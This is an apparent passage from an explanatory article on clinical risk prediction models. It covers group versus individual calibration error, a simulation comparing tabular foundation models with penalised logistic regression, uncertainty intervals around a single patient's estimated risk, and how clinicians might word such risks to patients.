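For some decisions, a group average is enough. Sesia and Svetnik (2025), in *Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon*, consider a cancer trial of milder treatment that should admit only low-risk patients, with at most 10% having an event within three months. They choose a cut-off on a model's predictions so that the admitted group is likely to meet this target, even when some of the data are censored. The trial's organisers can use this guarantee to plan, but a group with a 10% risk could consist of patients at 2% and patients at 18%, and a patient can't tell from the guarantee which risk is theirs.

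### A simulation with known true risks

Ebrahim tested recalibration in simulations, where the true risks are known, so errors can be measured for individuals as well as groups. Ebrahim registered the study in October 2026, before the main run. It compared the three pretrained neural networks, known as tabular foundation models, with standard methods such as penalised logistic regression. The outcomes were binary, with no survival times or censoring.

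The group error was the ICI, calculated from true risks instead of outcomes. The table shows it for models built on 3,000 patients, 10% of whom had the event on average. The ranges cover four ways of generating the true risks.

| Method | Group error |
|---|---|
| Penalised logistic regression | 0.6 to 0.9 points |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 0.7 points |
| TabICLv2 | 1.3 points |

The third foundation model, Mitra-v2, did about as well as the logistic regression.

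Ebrahim also defines an individual error, the average gap between each patient's prediction and that patient's true risk, but the main article gives no figures for it. In the example with 200 patients, the group error is zero and the individual error is 20 points. The individual error can't be smaller than the group error, because errors in opposite directions cancel out only in the group error.

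In one of the four set-ups, the effect of some characteristics depends on others, which the logistic regression can't represent. We roughly estimate from the published formulas that its individual error there is about 2 points, even with unlimited data. That is more than twice its group error with 3,000 patients, and it is large when the average risk is 10%.

### How uncertain is one patient's estimate?

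Even if a model uses the right characteristics, its estimate for a patient depends on which past patients happened to be in the data. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, built two models of the risk of dying within 30 days of a heart attack, one from 40,830 patients and the other from 500 of them. They rebuilt each model 10,000 times on resampled data. With the data from 500 patients, one patient had an estimated risk of 24% and a 95% interval from about 8% to 58%.

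CRASH, a published calculator for head injuries, shows its users such intervals. For an invented 54-year-old, it gives a 59% risk of death or severe disability at six months, with an interval from 48% to 69%. *Effective sample size* (Thomassen, le Cessie and colleagues, 2023) suggests expressing this kind of uncertainty as the number of similar patients a prediction is effectively based on. For the 54-year-old, that number would be about 80.

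An interval like this describes uncertainty about the probability, not about the outcome. A card dealt from a shuffled deck has exactly a 75% chance of not being a diamond, although nobody knows which card it will be. Dawid criticises a 2007 paper that gave an interval of 12% to 99% for a single deal of this kind.

The usual intervals leave out other sources of uncertainty. Barreñada and colleagues used 59,400 models to estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour was malignant in each of the same 100 patients. The models differed in their training samples, statistical methods, definitions of measurements and the hospital that supplied the data.

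| What varied | Patients used to build each model | Average width of a patient's 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Sample only | 400 | 22 points |
| Sample only | 10,000 | 4 points |
| Everything | 10,000 | 39 points |

For one patient, the range was 99 points wide. Yet the models' average AUC was 0.92 to 0.93, and their average calibration was about the same as when only the sample varied. More data hardly reduced the variation from the other sources. With 10,000 patients and a 10% threshold for recommending surgery, 11% of the models, on average, disagreed with the majority about a given patient.

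The larger data sets were synthetic. A hospital could rule out some of the 59,400 models by checking their calibration on its own patients, but many would pass, and a patient normally sees only one model's prediction.

Riley and colleagues want developers to measure and publish this uncertainty, but they don't think doctors should always mention it. The patient groups they spoke with generally wanted to know about it. A relative of someone with Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, recalled a consultant's estimate of a "70% chance of survival" and wondered how reliable it could have been. The relative thought an interval might have changed the treatment and would have helped the family weigh its benefits against its side effects.

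The main argument against showing intervals is that a 70% chance already expresses uncertainty, and a range around it adds a second kind that is hard to explain. The range might also make patients anxious or reduce their trust in doctors. The relative accepted that some people would not want the information, especially if only one treatment is available.

The same interval can also matter to one patient and not to another. Riley and colleagues imagine a man with an estimated 0.5% risk of prostate cancer and an interval from 0.1% to 10%. At 85 and in poor health, he might decide against a biopsy whatever his true risk. At 40, he might want more tests because his risk could be as high as 10%. It therefore seems best to have the interval ready and offer it when it could affect a decision or when the patient asks.

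### What a clinician can say

*Predicting Adverse Health Outcomes in Long-Term Survivors of a Childhood Cancer* advises telling a patient with an estimated 11% risk of heart disease that 11 of 100 people with the same risk factors will develop it, rather than that the patient has an 11% chance. Riley and colleagues suggest similar wording about 100 people with the same characteristics.

A calibration check supports a slightly weaker statement, about people with the same *prediction*. In Riley and colleagues' breast cancer example, the calibration curve showed that patients with a predicted risk of 20% had an observed risk between 25% and 45%, so a doctor who had seen that curve should not give a patient the 20% figure.

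"Your chance is 70%" is defensible shorthand if the patient understands that the number depends on what the model takes into account. According to *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, guidance in England stresses that heart risk calculators are only approximate for a specific patient and that doctors should use them alongside their own judgement.

If the model was well calibrated at five years in recent patients who had similar treatment, a clinician could truthfully say: "This estimate uses your age, the stage of your tumour and your blood results. Out of 100 people with the same estimate, we'd expect about 70 to be alive in five years and about 30 to have died. I can't tell you which group you'll be in. The estimate leaves out some things about you, such as how fit you are, and including them could make it higher or lower."
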